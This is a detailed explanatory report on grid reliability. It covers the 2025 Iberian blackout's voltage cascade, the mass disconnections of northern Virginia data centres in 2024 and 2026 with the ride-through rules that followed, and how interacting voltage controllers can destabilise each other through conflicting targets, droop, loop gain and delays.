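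Experts disagree about how well the measures damped the oscillations. Red Eléctrica (2025) calls the change to the direct-current link highly effective, and ENTSO-E's panel also found that the measures calmed the swings. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by a US research institute, found almost no damping in the periods it examined and concluded that staff had treated symptoms. Iberdrola and Endesa, power companies with an interest in how people judge Red Eléctrica, paid for that review. ENTSO-E's panel included one expert from Red Eléctrica, but most members came from elsewhere, so the panel's account is safer to rely on. EPRI's count of more than 100 manual switching actions that morning is useful whichever account is right. Each action changed the voltage, and staff could act faster than their software could recalculate the risks.

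### Ninety seconds in April

By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the main grid's voltage was below 420 kV, within its limits. Then, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* recounts, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW. Because their power factor was fixed, the large plants also absorbed less reactive power. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units at 100 MW absorbs only 12 at 60 MW. A plant that was controlling voltage would have absorbed more as the voltage rose.

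The table follows the devices that disconnected after that.

| Time | What disconnected | Whose equipment | What it protected | Did it work as set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Rooftop solar systems | Households and businesses | The solar equipment and nearby wiring | Apparently, since the losses matched the rises in voltage |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada, taking 355 MW with it | Power plant companies | The transformer, from high voltage | Yes |
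| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Solar and wind plants: 727 MW near Badajoz, then 928 MW in five provinces | Power plant companies | The plants, mainly from high voltage | Often, but some settings broke the rules |
| From 12:33:19 | Groups of customers in Spain and Portugal | Grid companies | The grid, from falling frequency | Yes |
| By 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to Morocco and France | Grid companies | The neighbouring grids | Yes |

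Every plant that disconnected raised the voltage for those that remained. The reactive power it had been absorbing stayed on the grid, and the lines that had carried its output now carried less, so they absorbed less reactive power too. Small rooftop systems contributed when they switched off, because nearby towns then drew more power from the main grid, and ENTSO-E found that this reduced the load on some of that grid's lines. As the voltage reached the limits of more plants, they also disconnected.

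The emergency system made the voltage problem worse. As Spain lost generation, frequency fell, and relays began to disconnect customers to bring demand back into line with supply, which is the standard remedy for a power shortage. But customers also absorb reactive power, and supplying them puts load on the lines, so Bialek concludes that disconnecting them tended to push the voltage up. In the terms used for phone networks, this was an indirect conflict. Both sets of relays measured correctly, but the relays that disconnected customers to restore frequency worsened the high voltage that triggered the relays meant to protect equipment.

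The main problem in the Iberian blackout was voltage control. Some commentators blamed a lack of inertia, the momentum of heavy spinning generators, which slows changes in frequency. But UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia.

### Settings that left no margin

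Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV grids between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times. Its power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Red Eléctrica could therefore follow the rules and still run the grid at a voltage where some plants were allowed to disconnect.

Many plants disconnected even earlier, while the main grid was still below 435 kV. Some owners had set their relays to trip below the required limit, and some relays tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief rise in voltage pass. These relays worked as configured, but their settings were wrong. Other disconnections may have been justified. Many Spanish renewable plants connect through shared substations owned by third parties, where a transformer links the plants' 220 kV network to the 400 kV grid. EPRI notes that a fast change on the 400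 kV side can cause excessive voltage on the 220 kV side. A relay there could correctly detect danger while Red Eléctrica's instruments showed a voltage within limits.

Nobody can sort every early disconnection into one group or the other. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that some plant owners said they had no recordings of the fault. Investigators also could not be sure of the order of many events, because they happened close together and the companies' clocks did not agree precisely enough. The general mechanism is well established, but each plant's share of the blame is less certain, and the panel's mandate did not cover liability.

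Power Magazine lists 23 recommendations from the final report, including two that amend advice from a 2024 blackout investigation in southeast Europe. The main ones are:

- Power plants should adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, and should change their output more smoothly.
- Grid companies should automate shunt reactors and monitor how much reactive power they have in reserve.
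- Spain should keep its grid within the usual European range of 380 to 420 kV.
- Grid companies should check the protection settings of power plants and investigate unexpected disconnections even on days when nothing else goes wrong.
- New small solar systems should be able to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage.
- Emergency plans should respond to fast changes in voltage as well as to falling frequency.

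The recommendations are voluntary, although ENTSO-E says the technology for them already exists. Spain changed its rules on 12 June 2025 to let renewable plants help control voltage. Checks on protection settings may be harder to sustain, because the settings belong to many companies and can drift out of alignment for years without causing visible trouble. The panel also urged regulators to use incentives and penalties, since some plants had missed their reactive power targets at no cost to themselves.

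### Fixed settings and learned behaviour

The relay on the Sammis-Star line had no data on whether the next line could carry the extra power, and a Spanish solar plant's relay could not detect that its neighbours were a few kilovolts from their own limits. An AI controller with only local measurements and its owner's objective would lack the same kind of information, however well its developers had trained it.

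People had much more time to intervene in Ohio than in Spain. In Ohio, an hour passed between the loss of FirstEnergy's first 345 kV line and the loss of Sammis-Star, and better alarms or a more persuasive phone call might have been enough to prevent the blackout. In Spain, the grid collapsed within about 90 seconds of the first disconnections, too fast for anyone to step in.

The comparison with AI is weakest on predictability, because relays follow simple, known rules. A relay's rule can be stated in one sentence, such as "disconnect if the impedance stays below 80 ohms for a second". Engineers can simulate thousands of these rules together before anything goes wrong, and a regulator can check a setting against a formula, as under PRC-023. A controller that learned its behaviour from data has no single number to check. It may respond strangely to conditions that were rare in its training,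 and a software update can make earlier studies of its behaviour out of date.

The comparison with relays may also be too harsh, because relays can only disconnect equipment or leave it connected. A battery's controller can change its output in small steps and reverse a mistake a second later. A well-trained program might even recognise the kind of overload that the relays misidentified in 2003. But controllers that make continuous adjustments can also cause trouble, as the renewable plant behind the 12:03 oscillation did.

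Fixed settings also did not mean that anyone had studied them together. Spain's grid had relays that broke the rules, rooftop systems that grid companies could not monitor, and an emergency plan not designed for high voltage. According to Bialek, engineers generally understand how a single inverter (the device that connects a solar panel or battery to the grid) behaves, but do not yet fully understand how thousands of electronic devices interact.

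## Why do data centres leave the grid all at once?

Data centres leave the grid together because one short circuit lowers the voltage across a district, and the backup systems there have similar settings. Each system switches its building to batteries or generators to protect the computers. The computers keep running, so nothing has gone wrong for the owner, but the grid loses the demand of dozens of sites within seconds. Northern Virginia lost about 1,500 MW of demand this way on 10 July 2024 and about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026.

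These backup systems follow fixed rules, even where the computers they protect run AI. Their behaviour is still the closest case so far to a conflict between many companies' AI controllers, because the data centre owners chose their settings separately and the grid operators did not know them.

### From a voltage dip to a diesel generator

A short circuit on a power line lowers the voltage nearby until relays disconnect the line. Engineers call this a normally cleared fault if the relays and circuit breakers work as designed. The fault usually lasts less than a tenth of a second, and most customers hardly notice.

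Computers are sensitive to voltage changes, so data centres put an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between them and the grid. When the voltage leaves the permitted range, the UPS switches the computers to battery power almost instantly. The batteries last only long enough to cover a brief disturbance or to start the site's generators.

How long a data centre stays off the grid after a voltage dip depends on its type of uninterruptible power supply (UPS), according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025. Some sites have central battery systems of 2 to 5 MW each, and others have small ones of 3 or 4 kW inside each rack of computers. Both kinds normally return the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. In a diesel rotary system, a spinning flywheel keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.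 Staff usually have to switch these sites back to the grid by hand, so their demand can be gone for hours.

At some sites, the control software also counts voltage disturbances. If it counts too many in a short time, typically three within one minute, it transfers the site to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it manually. Even a battery site that would otherwise have returned to the grid by itself can therefore stay off. The rule presumably exists because three dips in a minute suggest more will follow, and a battery that keeps discharging might run out before the grid settles.

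The cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage, and a data centre cannot run for long without cooling.

### Why neighbouring sites act together

According to *Data Center Event*, a set of NERC slides (Bauer, 2025), the 2024 loss came from about 60 separate points of demand at 25 to 30 substations. The individual losses ranged from 2 to 85 MW. A grid can easily absorb one loss of that size, but the combined loss exceeded the output of most nuclear reactors.

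The sites left the grid together partly because a voltage dip reaches every building in the area at practically the same time. They also had similar voltage limits. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told NERC that its members design to the ITIC curve, a computer industry guideline on how far voltage can stray from normal, and for how long, before equipment might fail.

Shalin Savalia, a power systems designer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, gives two more reasons in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. As the industry grew, companies copied the same reference designs from campus to campus. They also had good reason to set the limits cautiously, because switching to a battery costs the owner almost nothing, while a rack of computers losing power can be very expensive. In Savalia's view, no individual setting was wrong, and the practice dates from when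 data centres were too small to affect the grid.

The relays on power lines have staggered delays, but the thousands of nearly identical devices in a district of data centres do not. Staggering their delays would require competing companies to agree, or someone with authority over all the companies to set a rule.

### Three dips in sixteen seconds

The fault of 10 July 2024 began at about seven in the evening, when a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line and left a permanent short circuit. Arresters protect lines from voltage surges. The relays disconnected the line correctly, but automatic reclosing then switched it back on.

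Grid companies use automatic reclosing because most faults on overhead lines are brief. Lightning or a falling branch causes a short circuit, the relays cut the current, and the line is usually fit for service again moments later. If the fault is permanent, however, every attempt to reclose creates another short circuit and another dip. This line had three attempts at each end, and after the first they took place at different times. The result was six dips in 82 seconds:

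| Dip | Seconds after the first | Cause | Length in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The arrester failed | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends reclosed together | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | One end reclosed again | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | The other end reclosed again | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | The first end made its last attempt | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | The other end made its last attempt | 59 |

Each dip cut voltage in the area to between 25% and 40% of normal. The dips lasted only about a third of a second in total, but three occurred within the first 16 seconds, well inside the one-minute limit of a typical counter. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid for hours, none of it disconnected by utility equipment.

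NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reclosing sequence and the counters. The grid company had set its equipment to restore a line quickly, and the data centres had set theirs to avoid an unreliable supply. Investigators could see that the demand had not come back, but according to Bauer's slides they were puzzled until the Data Center Coalition mentioned the counters on a call. Apparently nobody had identified the link before then, so it was what people who work on phone networks call an implicit conflict.

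Either the grid company or the data centres could have avoided the disconnection. If the first end of the line had waited more than a minute before its second attempt to reclose, a counter set to three dips in a minute would not have tripped at that point, but the grid would have been without the line for longer. The data centres could have raised the number of dips needed to trip the counter, or removed the counter. NERC advised grid companies to consider the possible loss of demand when they configure reclosing.

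The loss did little harm that evening. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 107% of normal, and grid staff brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which supply reactive power. NERC was more concerned about future events, because companies have long planned for the sudden loss of large power plants but not of this much demand. It also warned that demand returning all at once could cause a second disturbance.

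### Two waves in July 2026

Another 1,500 MW or so left the grid in the same part of Virginia on 17 February 2025. According to Savalia, NERC counted two losses of more than 1,000 MW and many smaller ones at data centres in 2025. Cryptocurrency mines have also cut their demand after normally cleared faults, and NERC (2026) published a separate review of those cases in January.

The largest loss so far came on the morning of 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's preliminary account and that of Dominion Energy, the local utility. A conductor pulled loose on a 230 kV line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let a connection overheat. Relays cleared the resulting short circuit within three cycles (a twentieth of a second), and the line began to reclose.

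After an immediate first attempt to reclose, the line made further attempts 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the fault. These intervals were almost exactly those of July 2024, although NERC had advised grid companies eighteen months before this fault to take data centres into account when setting up reclosing.

Dominion's timeline records a 2,970 MW drop in demand at 07:56:33, three seconds after the fourth dip, and a second drop of 1,099 MW at 07:57:40. Both companies say the first drop caused the second. The loss of demand raised the voltage, as the loss of solar plants had in Spain, and the high voltage caused more data centres to switch to backup. By this account, the event was a small cascade in which the first group's protection set off the second group's.

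The explanation is plausible, but the second drop came ten seconds after the line's last failed attempt to reclose, so repeated dips may also have contributed. PJM has said only that the transfer was likely due to how the sites respond to voltage disturbances.

The totals don't quite match either. Dominion's two drops add up to 4,069 MW, but it measured a fall of 3,869 MW in its own area. PJM's load fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205, which it rounds to "approximately 3,800". The preliminary findings don't explain the differences. Some sites may have returned before others left, which would make the drops add up to more than the net loss. The companies' clocks or meters may also differ, since PJM's chart shows the low of 96,205 MW at 07:56:45, almost a minute before the second drop in Dominion's timeline.

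By any of these counts, the loss was very large for the area. The two data centre clusters involved, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, have reached separate peaks of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW. Well over half of that demand disappeared in less than two minutes.

Frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, an increase about twice as large as in 2024. PJM's area control error, its measure of imbalance, reached 3,928 MW. PJM ordered power plants to produce less and brought the error back within limits in nine minutes; NERC's standard allows 30. Dominion's staff and automatic equipment disconnected capacitor banks, and its staff connected two reactors. Nearby power plants also adjusted their reactive power automatically. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

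In August, *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, an article on PJM's news site, PJM Inside Lines, reported no significant effect on reliability. In November, when PJM was asking for new rules, it warned on the same site of "serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". The measurements support the milder August account of that morning. However, PJM already serves around 10,000 MW of large computational load and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030, so the same settings could cause a much bigger loss within a few years.

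### An alert to the wrong companies

NERC had already raised the alarm before the July event. On 4 May 2026 it issued NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), a Level 3 alert on computational load, meaning electricity demand from computers, chiefly in data centres and cryptocurrency mines. An earlier alert had shown that grid companies generally had no adequate procedures for such customers. The new one set out seven actions:

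| Action | Who should take it |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect data for simulating each site, including UPS settings, protection devices and how fast demand can rise or fall | Grid planners, with line owners |
| 2. Study how much computational load an area can support, and what happens if it disappears | Grid planners |
| 3. Review a site again if it grows, changes its settings or switches to a different use, such as AI training | Planning coordinators |
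| 4. Test sites before they enter service, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% with the computers running | Line owners |
| 5. Obtain sites' protection settings, and make sure that normally cleared faults do not force the grid to drop these customers | Grid planners and line owners |
| 6. Install fault recorders and share the recordings | Line owners |
| 7. Set up direct communication with sites and issue instructions to prevent emergencies | System operators and reliability coordinators |

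Together, these actions would address much of what went wrong in 2024. The first would have revealed the counters, and a fault recorder would have shown when each site left the grid.

But the alert went to grid companies, while the settings belonged to data centres, which NERC's standards did not cover. The difficulty is clearest in the fifth action, whose main requirement covers customers that the grid disconnects and explicitly excludes reductions that customers make themselves, as happened in Virginia. For those reductions, NERC asks line owners only to work with customers "where possible" on staying connected, up to the limits of the equipment.

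Even grid companies only had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August. NERC could not penalise them for not taking the actions.

### Mandatory standards, but not yet for ride-through

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, or FERC (2026), began to press for binding rules in June. It ordered PJM to show whether its existing terms dealt adequately with large loads, and expressed concern that they did not require these loads to stay connected during short disturbances of voltage or frequency, which is known as ride-through.

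On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, FERC directed NERC to file new or modified standards for computational loads by 31 December (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). FERC reasoned that the growth of data centres called for "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines", as quoted by PJM Inside Lines.

According to Mali (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, NERC's drafts included three new standards, CLO-001 to CLO-003, and changes to two existing ones on connecting equipment to the grid. As Wharton described the plan in August, grid companies would have to write connection requirements for computational sites. Planners would have to specify the data they need to simulate each site, including when it disconnects and how it recovers. The owners and operators of large sites would also have to register with NERC.

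This first phase sets no minimum for ride-through, but NERC expects to add one in 2027. As Wharton describes it, a data centre could comply by accurately reporting that it will leave the grid at the third dip, unless the local grid company's own requirements forbid that.

The draft standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They would apply to computational loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In May, NERC was considering lower thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kV.

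The higher threshold could leave out much of the problem. In July 2024 each point of demand lost about 25 MW on average. One site can have several such points and may not lose all its demand at once, so it is hard to tell how many of those data centres the new standards would cover. Still, small sites with the same settings as large ones would respond to the same dip.

NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2 December 2026). Neither proposal was in force by early December.

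### What staying connected would require

PJM's proposal contains the ride-through requirement that NERC's first phase lacks. PJM filed it on 16 November and asked for it to take effect on 16 January 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). It covers computational sites of 50 MW or more. New sites would have to show compliance before connecting. Existing sites would have one year from the date the rules take effect or the date they begin commercial operation, whichever is later.

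The technical details appear in PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated 1 September, which PJM could still change before filing. The draft sets the minimum time that a site must stay connected at each level of voltage:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110% and up to 120% | 1 second |
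| 90% to 110% | No limit |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | Half a second |
| Below 50% | A quarter of a second |

The dips of July 2024 fell in the lowest band and lasted no more than 66 milliseconds, well within the time for which a site would have had to stay connected. While the voltage is below 50% of normal, a connected site may reduce its consumption as far as it needs to, for example by switching to batteries, but it must return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering.

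The draft is stricter about shallow dips. When the voltage is between 50% and 90% of normal, a site may reduce its consumption only in proportion to the voltage. If the voltage falls to 60%, a site that was drawing 100 MW must keep drawing about 60 MW. A UPS that moves the whole load to batteries would break this rule even if it returned the load to the grid a second later. The rule matters because dips become shallower with distance from the fault, so far more sites may experience a shallow dip than a deep one.

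PJM also limits the use of counters. A site may not transfer to backup solely because of the number of dips if it is required to ride through each one. If the equipment cannot work without a counter, the site must withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds. The reclosing sequences of 2024 and 2026 each produced six dips in just over 80 seconds, so a site that only just met this requirement would withstand either sequence, with no margin for another dip.

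*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) compares the requirements that local utilities in PJM's region had already set. Dominion requires certain large customers to withstand at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. American Electric Power sets its minimum at two consecutive voltage disturbances. A data centre could meet that minimum and still disconnect at the third voltage dip, exactly as the Virginia sites did in 2024.

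Texas's utility commission acted before PJM, approving ride-through rules for ERCOT on 9 July 2026 that took effect on 1 August. The rules resemble PJM's draft in many respects, including the two-second limit for recovery. The part on dips between 50% and 80% will not apply in full until 2028. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, has drafted a stricter limit of one second.

The bigger difference is in how the rules treat existing sites. ERCOT's rules exempt data centres that were running or approved to start by 14 November 2025, and those that had signed a connection agreement before that date. This spares owners an expensive refit, but it leaves the present settings in place at many of the sites that could disconnect at the same time. PJM would give existing sites a year to comply, and could demand compliance within 90 days from any site that contributes to voltage collapse or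 a cascading loss of demand.

A rule on disconnection needs a companion rule on return. If thousands of megawatts of demand come back in two seconds, power plants that have started to reduce their output cannot raise it again as quickly. PJM's draft allows a slower return where studies show the grid needs one, and PJM plans to set limits in early 2027 on how fast large sites may change their demand.

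### Equipment, cost and the grid operators' reply

Data centre owners have reason to be cautious about staying connected during a dip. Savalia explains that a site must then let the disturbance travel further into the building than its designers intended. Some sites can do this by changing settings. Others need a redesign that could take years, or new firmware from a supplier that never planned for such adjustments, and some existing equipment cannot ride through a dip at all. Owners would also have to pay for fault recorders and accept the risk of running tests on live computers. Nobody has published a reliable total for these costs.

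The owners bear that expense and risk, while most of the benefit goes to other users of the grid. A company also gains little by acting alone, because its site is too small to prevent a mass disconnection. It would accept more risk to its computers while its competitors kept the old settings.

PJM's engineers reply that the sites are reacting to events any customer should expect. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said after the July event that the fault had cleared normally and that data centres "should not disconnect from the grid". Bernabeu thinks they are too sensitive to voltage and disconnect too early. Wind and solar plants had a similar problem, and PJM approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, called the current way of operating "unsustainable", according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards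 to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026).

PJM's draft makes some allowance for equipment by letting cooling systems disconnect when voltage falls below 35%, and PJM says it is looking for ways to give existing sites more time. The cooling exemption is necessary, but voltage fell as low as 25% in 2024. In such a dip, a site could lose its cooling within the rules and still have to bring its computers back onto the grid within two seconds.

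The two sides come closest to agreeing about the counters. Even Savalia, who designs data centres, wants the industry to retire schemes that keep a campus off the grid for hours. Removing them would have prevented much of the 2024 loss, because battery systems normally return to the grid by themselves, and it should cost far less than replacing a diesel rotary system. It would help less at sites that disconnect because of high voltage, as the second group reportedly did in July 2026.

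In return, Savalia asks grid companies to publish the reclosing sequences on the lines that feed data centres, because owners cannot coordinate their settings without them. Grid companies should also ask each new site what it can withstand. Under ERCOT's guidance, planners who lack this information should assume that a data centre will disconnect if voltage stays below 75% for 20 milliseconds and will not reconnect during the simulation. An owner with better equipment can therefore gain by documenting it, since planners who expect the site to stay connected have less reason to limit how much power it can draw.

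## When do two sensible controllers destabilise each other?

Two controllers that work well alone can destabilise each other if they are set to hold the same quantity at different values, if each reacts too strongly to the other, or if they act on old measurements. Most controllers, unlike relays and data-centre backup systems, adjust an output continuously or in small steps, so a conflict can build up while the readings still look normal.

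### Two targets for one voltage

Suppose two companies each own a battery at the same point on a grid. Each battery's controller adjusts the voltage there by supplying or absorbing reactive power. Engineers express the voltage, V, as a share of its nominal value, so 1.00 is normal. One controller aims for 1.02, perhaps because its owner supplies customers at the far end of a long line. The other aims for 0.98, perhaps because solar panels near its owner's customers already push the voltage up. Each changes its output, q, at 0.5 times its error per second:

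rate of change of q1 = 0.5 × (1.02 − V)

rate of change of q2 = 0.5 × (0.98 − V)

At V = 1.00, q1 rises by 0.01 a second and q2 falls by 0.01. The two changes cancel, so the voltage stays at 1.00, but the difference between the outputs grows by 0.02 a second. If each output can range from −0.5 to +0.5, the difference reaches 1.0 after 50 seconds and both batteries are at their limits.

Someone watching only the voltage would notice nothing during those 50 seconds, while one battery supplies reactive power that the other absorbs, which heats the equipment and uses up capacity. Once both batteries are at their limits, neither controller responds to any voltage between 0.98 and 1.02, because one is still requesting more output than its battery can give and the other is requesting less than its battery's minimum. If the second battery could only go down to −0.3, it would reach its limit after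 30 seconds. The first controller would then push the voltage up towards its own target because its company has the bigger battery, even though nobody had decided that this target should take priority.

Transformers can do the same thing. Many have a tap changer, a switch that raises or lowers the output voltage in steps. GE's *KVGC 202 Technical Manual* describes two transformers that supply the same equipment, each with its own voltage regulator. When demand rises and the voltage drops, tiny differences between the components make one regulator act first. The voltage recovers, so the other regulator does nothing. When demand falls, the other regulator may be the first to step down. As demand rises and falls over the day, the two tap changers move apart until they reach opposite ends of their range and can no longer control the voltage. GE calls this runaway. *Power System Operation and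 Control Solutions Using IEC 61850* (Hampson, 2018) gives an example in which one transformer is a step up at 11.1 kV and the other a step down at 10.9 kV. Together they still supply 11 kV, but a useless current circulates between them.

Data centres have had a similar problem with humidity. One cooling unit dries the air, then a nearby unit measures it as too dry and adds steam. ENERGY STAR's *Make Humidification Adjustments* says early papers called this "extremely common". It recommends accepting a wider range of humidity or leaving humidity control to one or two units placed far apart, either of which is easy for a single owner to do.

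Even identical targets don't solve the problem, because no two sensors agree perfectly. If both batteries aimed for 1.00 and their sensors differed by 0.001, they would still reach their limits after about 33 minutes. *Robust Decentralized Secondary Frequency Control in Power Systems* (Weitenberg, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) shows more generally that a system with controllers that correct frequency in this way has no steady state unless all their measurement errors are exactly equal.

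### How droop settles the disagreement

Droop is a rule that lowers a controller's target in proportion to its own output. With D as the amount of droop, the two controllers become:

rate of change of q1 = 0.5 × (1.02 − D × q1 − V)

rate of change of q2 = 0.5 × (0.98 − D × q2 − V)

Subtracting one from the other gives:

rate of change of (q1 − q2) = 0.5 × (0.04 − D × (q1 − q2))

The difference now stops growing at 0.04/D. For D = 0.1 that is 0.4, with one battery at +0.2 and the other at −0.2. At that point both controllers have a target of 1.00, the first down from 1.02 and the second up from 0.98.

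The controllers settle this way without communicating. Without droop, both could settle only if the voltage were 1.02 and 0.98 at the same time. Droop makes the voltage at which each controller settles also depend on its own output, which is always available to it. If a controller's output is large and the voltage is still off target, droop shifts its target part of the way toward the actual voltage, regardless of what is opposing it.

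With droop, however, the voltage no longer returns exactly to normal after a disturbance. Suppose each unit of output raises the voltage by 0.1, and heavy demand alone would pull it down to 0.97. With D = 0.1, the two controllers bring it back only to 0.99. Halving D would reduce this error but double the difference between the outputs to 0.8, and at D = 0.04 the batteries would reach their limits again. Weitenberg and colleagues find the same trade-off for frequency.

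Both companies also need to use droop. If only the first controller had it, the pair would still settle, but at the other company's target of 0.98, provided that company's battery was large enough. Each company would therefore do better by leaving droop out while the other kept it, which is a reason to require droop for both.

NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Guideline* (2018) recommends that plants regulating the voltage at the same point typically use droop and coordinate it with the grid company. In its example, a voltage change from 0.95 to 1.05 moves a plant from one end of its reactive power range to the other. This is the same slope as D = 0.1 for the two batteries. NERC calls it 5% droop but notes that others call it 10%, so two companies could both promise "5% droop" and program slopes that differ by a factor of two.

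### When reactions grow

Droop settles a standing disagreement, but controllers with compatible targets can still overreact to each other. Suppose the first controller changes its output by *a* units for every unit the second changes, and the second changes its output by *b* units for every unit the first changes. A disturbance of 1 in the first controller's output comes back as *a* × *b* after one round and (*a* × *b*)ⁿ after *n* rounds. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.8, the product is 0.72 and the disturbance shrinks to about 0.19 after five rounds. If *a* is 1.5 instead, the product is 1.2 and the disturbance grows to about 2.5 over the same five rounds.

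If the product is negative, the change reverses direction each round, so the outputs oscillate. Whether the product is positive or negative, the disturbance grows if the product's size is above 1. Neither company can work out the product from its own slope alone, but either could bring its size below 1 by responding less.

With many controllers on a network, the same idea needs a table of numbers in place of a single product. Russell, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control*, model inverters that measure their local voltage and adjust their reactive power one second later:

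next voltages = J × K × present voltages + a constant

K contains the slope of each inverter's response. J contains the grid's sensitivities, meaning how far the voltage at one point moves when reactive power changes at another. The voltages settle only if the spectral radius of J × K is below 1. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which the most persistent pattern of errors grows or shrinks at each step.

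Russell and colleagues give sensitivities for two neighbouring points on a real local network, all between 1.55 and 1.61. A single inverter with a slope of 0.5 therefore multiplies an error by about 0.8 each second, so the error dies away. With the same inverter at both points, the factor is about 1.6, and the voltage swings further above and below its target each time, even though either inverter would pass a test on its own. Russell and colleagues warn that steep slopes can make the voltage oscillate or even collapse if nothing smooths the inverters' response.

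A stricter test would leave more margin. *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks* (2018) proves that local voltage control converges if a more cautious measure of slope times sensitivity stays below 1. Meeting this test weakens voltage control, so Russell and colleagues design close to the exact limit. Inverters can also filter their output so that it changes gradually. Earlier work found that this guarantees stability, but the main US technical standard for such inverters does not strictly require a filter.

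Controllers need margin because the sensitivities change when a line goes out of service. On 6 April 2026, a 500 kV line in the eastern North American grid was disconnected for work on a switch while another line nearby was already out. This left several solar plants weakly connected, so that a small change in reactive power would cause a large change in voltage. Voltage and reactive power began to swing about every 4.5 seconds over a wide area, and the swings died away when the line returned to service. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an initial analysis suggesting that the interaction between the solar plants' controllers and the surrounding grid became unstable. If so, controller settings that are safe on most days can become unsafe because of maintenance on another company's line.

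However, Miller (2024) reports from experience that most oscillations start with a single "bad actor", such as a plant with a badly tuned or broken controller. Miller's guide for grid engineers, *Diagnosis and Mitigation of Observed Oscillations in IBR-Dominant Power Systems*, advises ruling that out before looking for interactions between several owners' equipment, which may have no identifiable culprit. If two controllers have slopes of 0.5 and 3, the product is 1.5, and most engineers would blame the controller with the slope of 3. But two slopes of about 1.22 give almost the same product, with no obvious reason to blame one company over the other.

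### Acting on old measurements

A late correction can make a swing bigger. By the time it arrives, the voltage or power may have reversed, so that the correction pushes in the same direction as the swing. For a steady swing, the lag that a delay adds is:

lag in degrees = 360 × frequency in Hz × delay in seconds

At a phase lag of 180 degrees, the correction is half a cycle late and adds to the swing. If the gain around the whole loop is also greater than 1 at that frequency, the swing grows. One cycle of a 4 Hz swing takes 250 milliseconds, so a delay of 125 milliseconds is enough to reverse the correction. Other parts of the loop add lag too, so a shorter delay can have the same effect.

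Real delays are often this long. In a solar or wind plant, a central controller measures the voltage where the plant meets the grid and sends orders to the inverters. *Impact of Communication Delay and Sampling on Small-Signal Stability* (Ghimire, Venkatasubramanian and Torresan, 2025) lists five plants in France where those orders took 9 to 750 milliseconds to arrive and the controller sent a new one every 60 to 1,000 milliseconds. The paper also cites studies that linked delay to a 4 Hz oscillation at a Texas wind plant and a 0.1 Hz oscillation at a solar plant.

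A control loop can be unstable with a short delay but stable with a longer one. In one simple test system, the swings died away without any delay, grew with a delay of 0.2 seconds, and died away again with a delay of 1 second. An engineer who tests only the longest expected delay could therefore miss a dangerous shorter one. Adding delay is still a risky fix, since a simulated power plant was stable with a delay of 0.02 seconds and unstable at every longer delay reported. Making the loop respond more gently is safer, because no delay can destabilise a loop whose gain is below 1 at every frequency.

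Another remedy is to give the controllers very different speeds. If inverters have their own fast voltage control, NERC advises making the plant's central controller at least ten times slower. The inverters then finish reacting before the central controller acts again. Two companies can only arrange this if each knows how fast the other's controller is.

### Waiting times and minimum changes

Controllers that act in steps can use two simple rules to avoid repeatedly reacting to each other's adjustments. Under a minimum-change rule, a controller ignores errors, or rejects adjustments, that are too small to matter. A waiting time keeps it from adjusting again until its last adjustment has had time to show up in the measurements.

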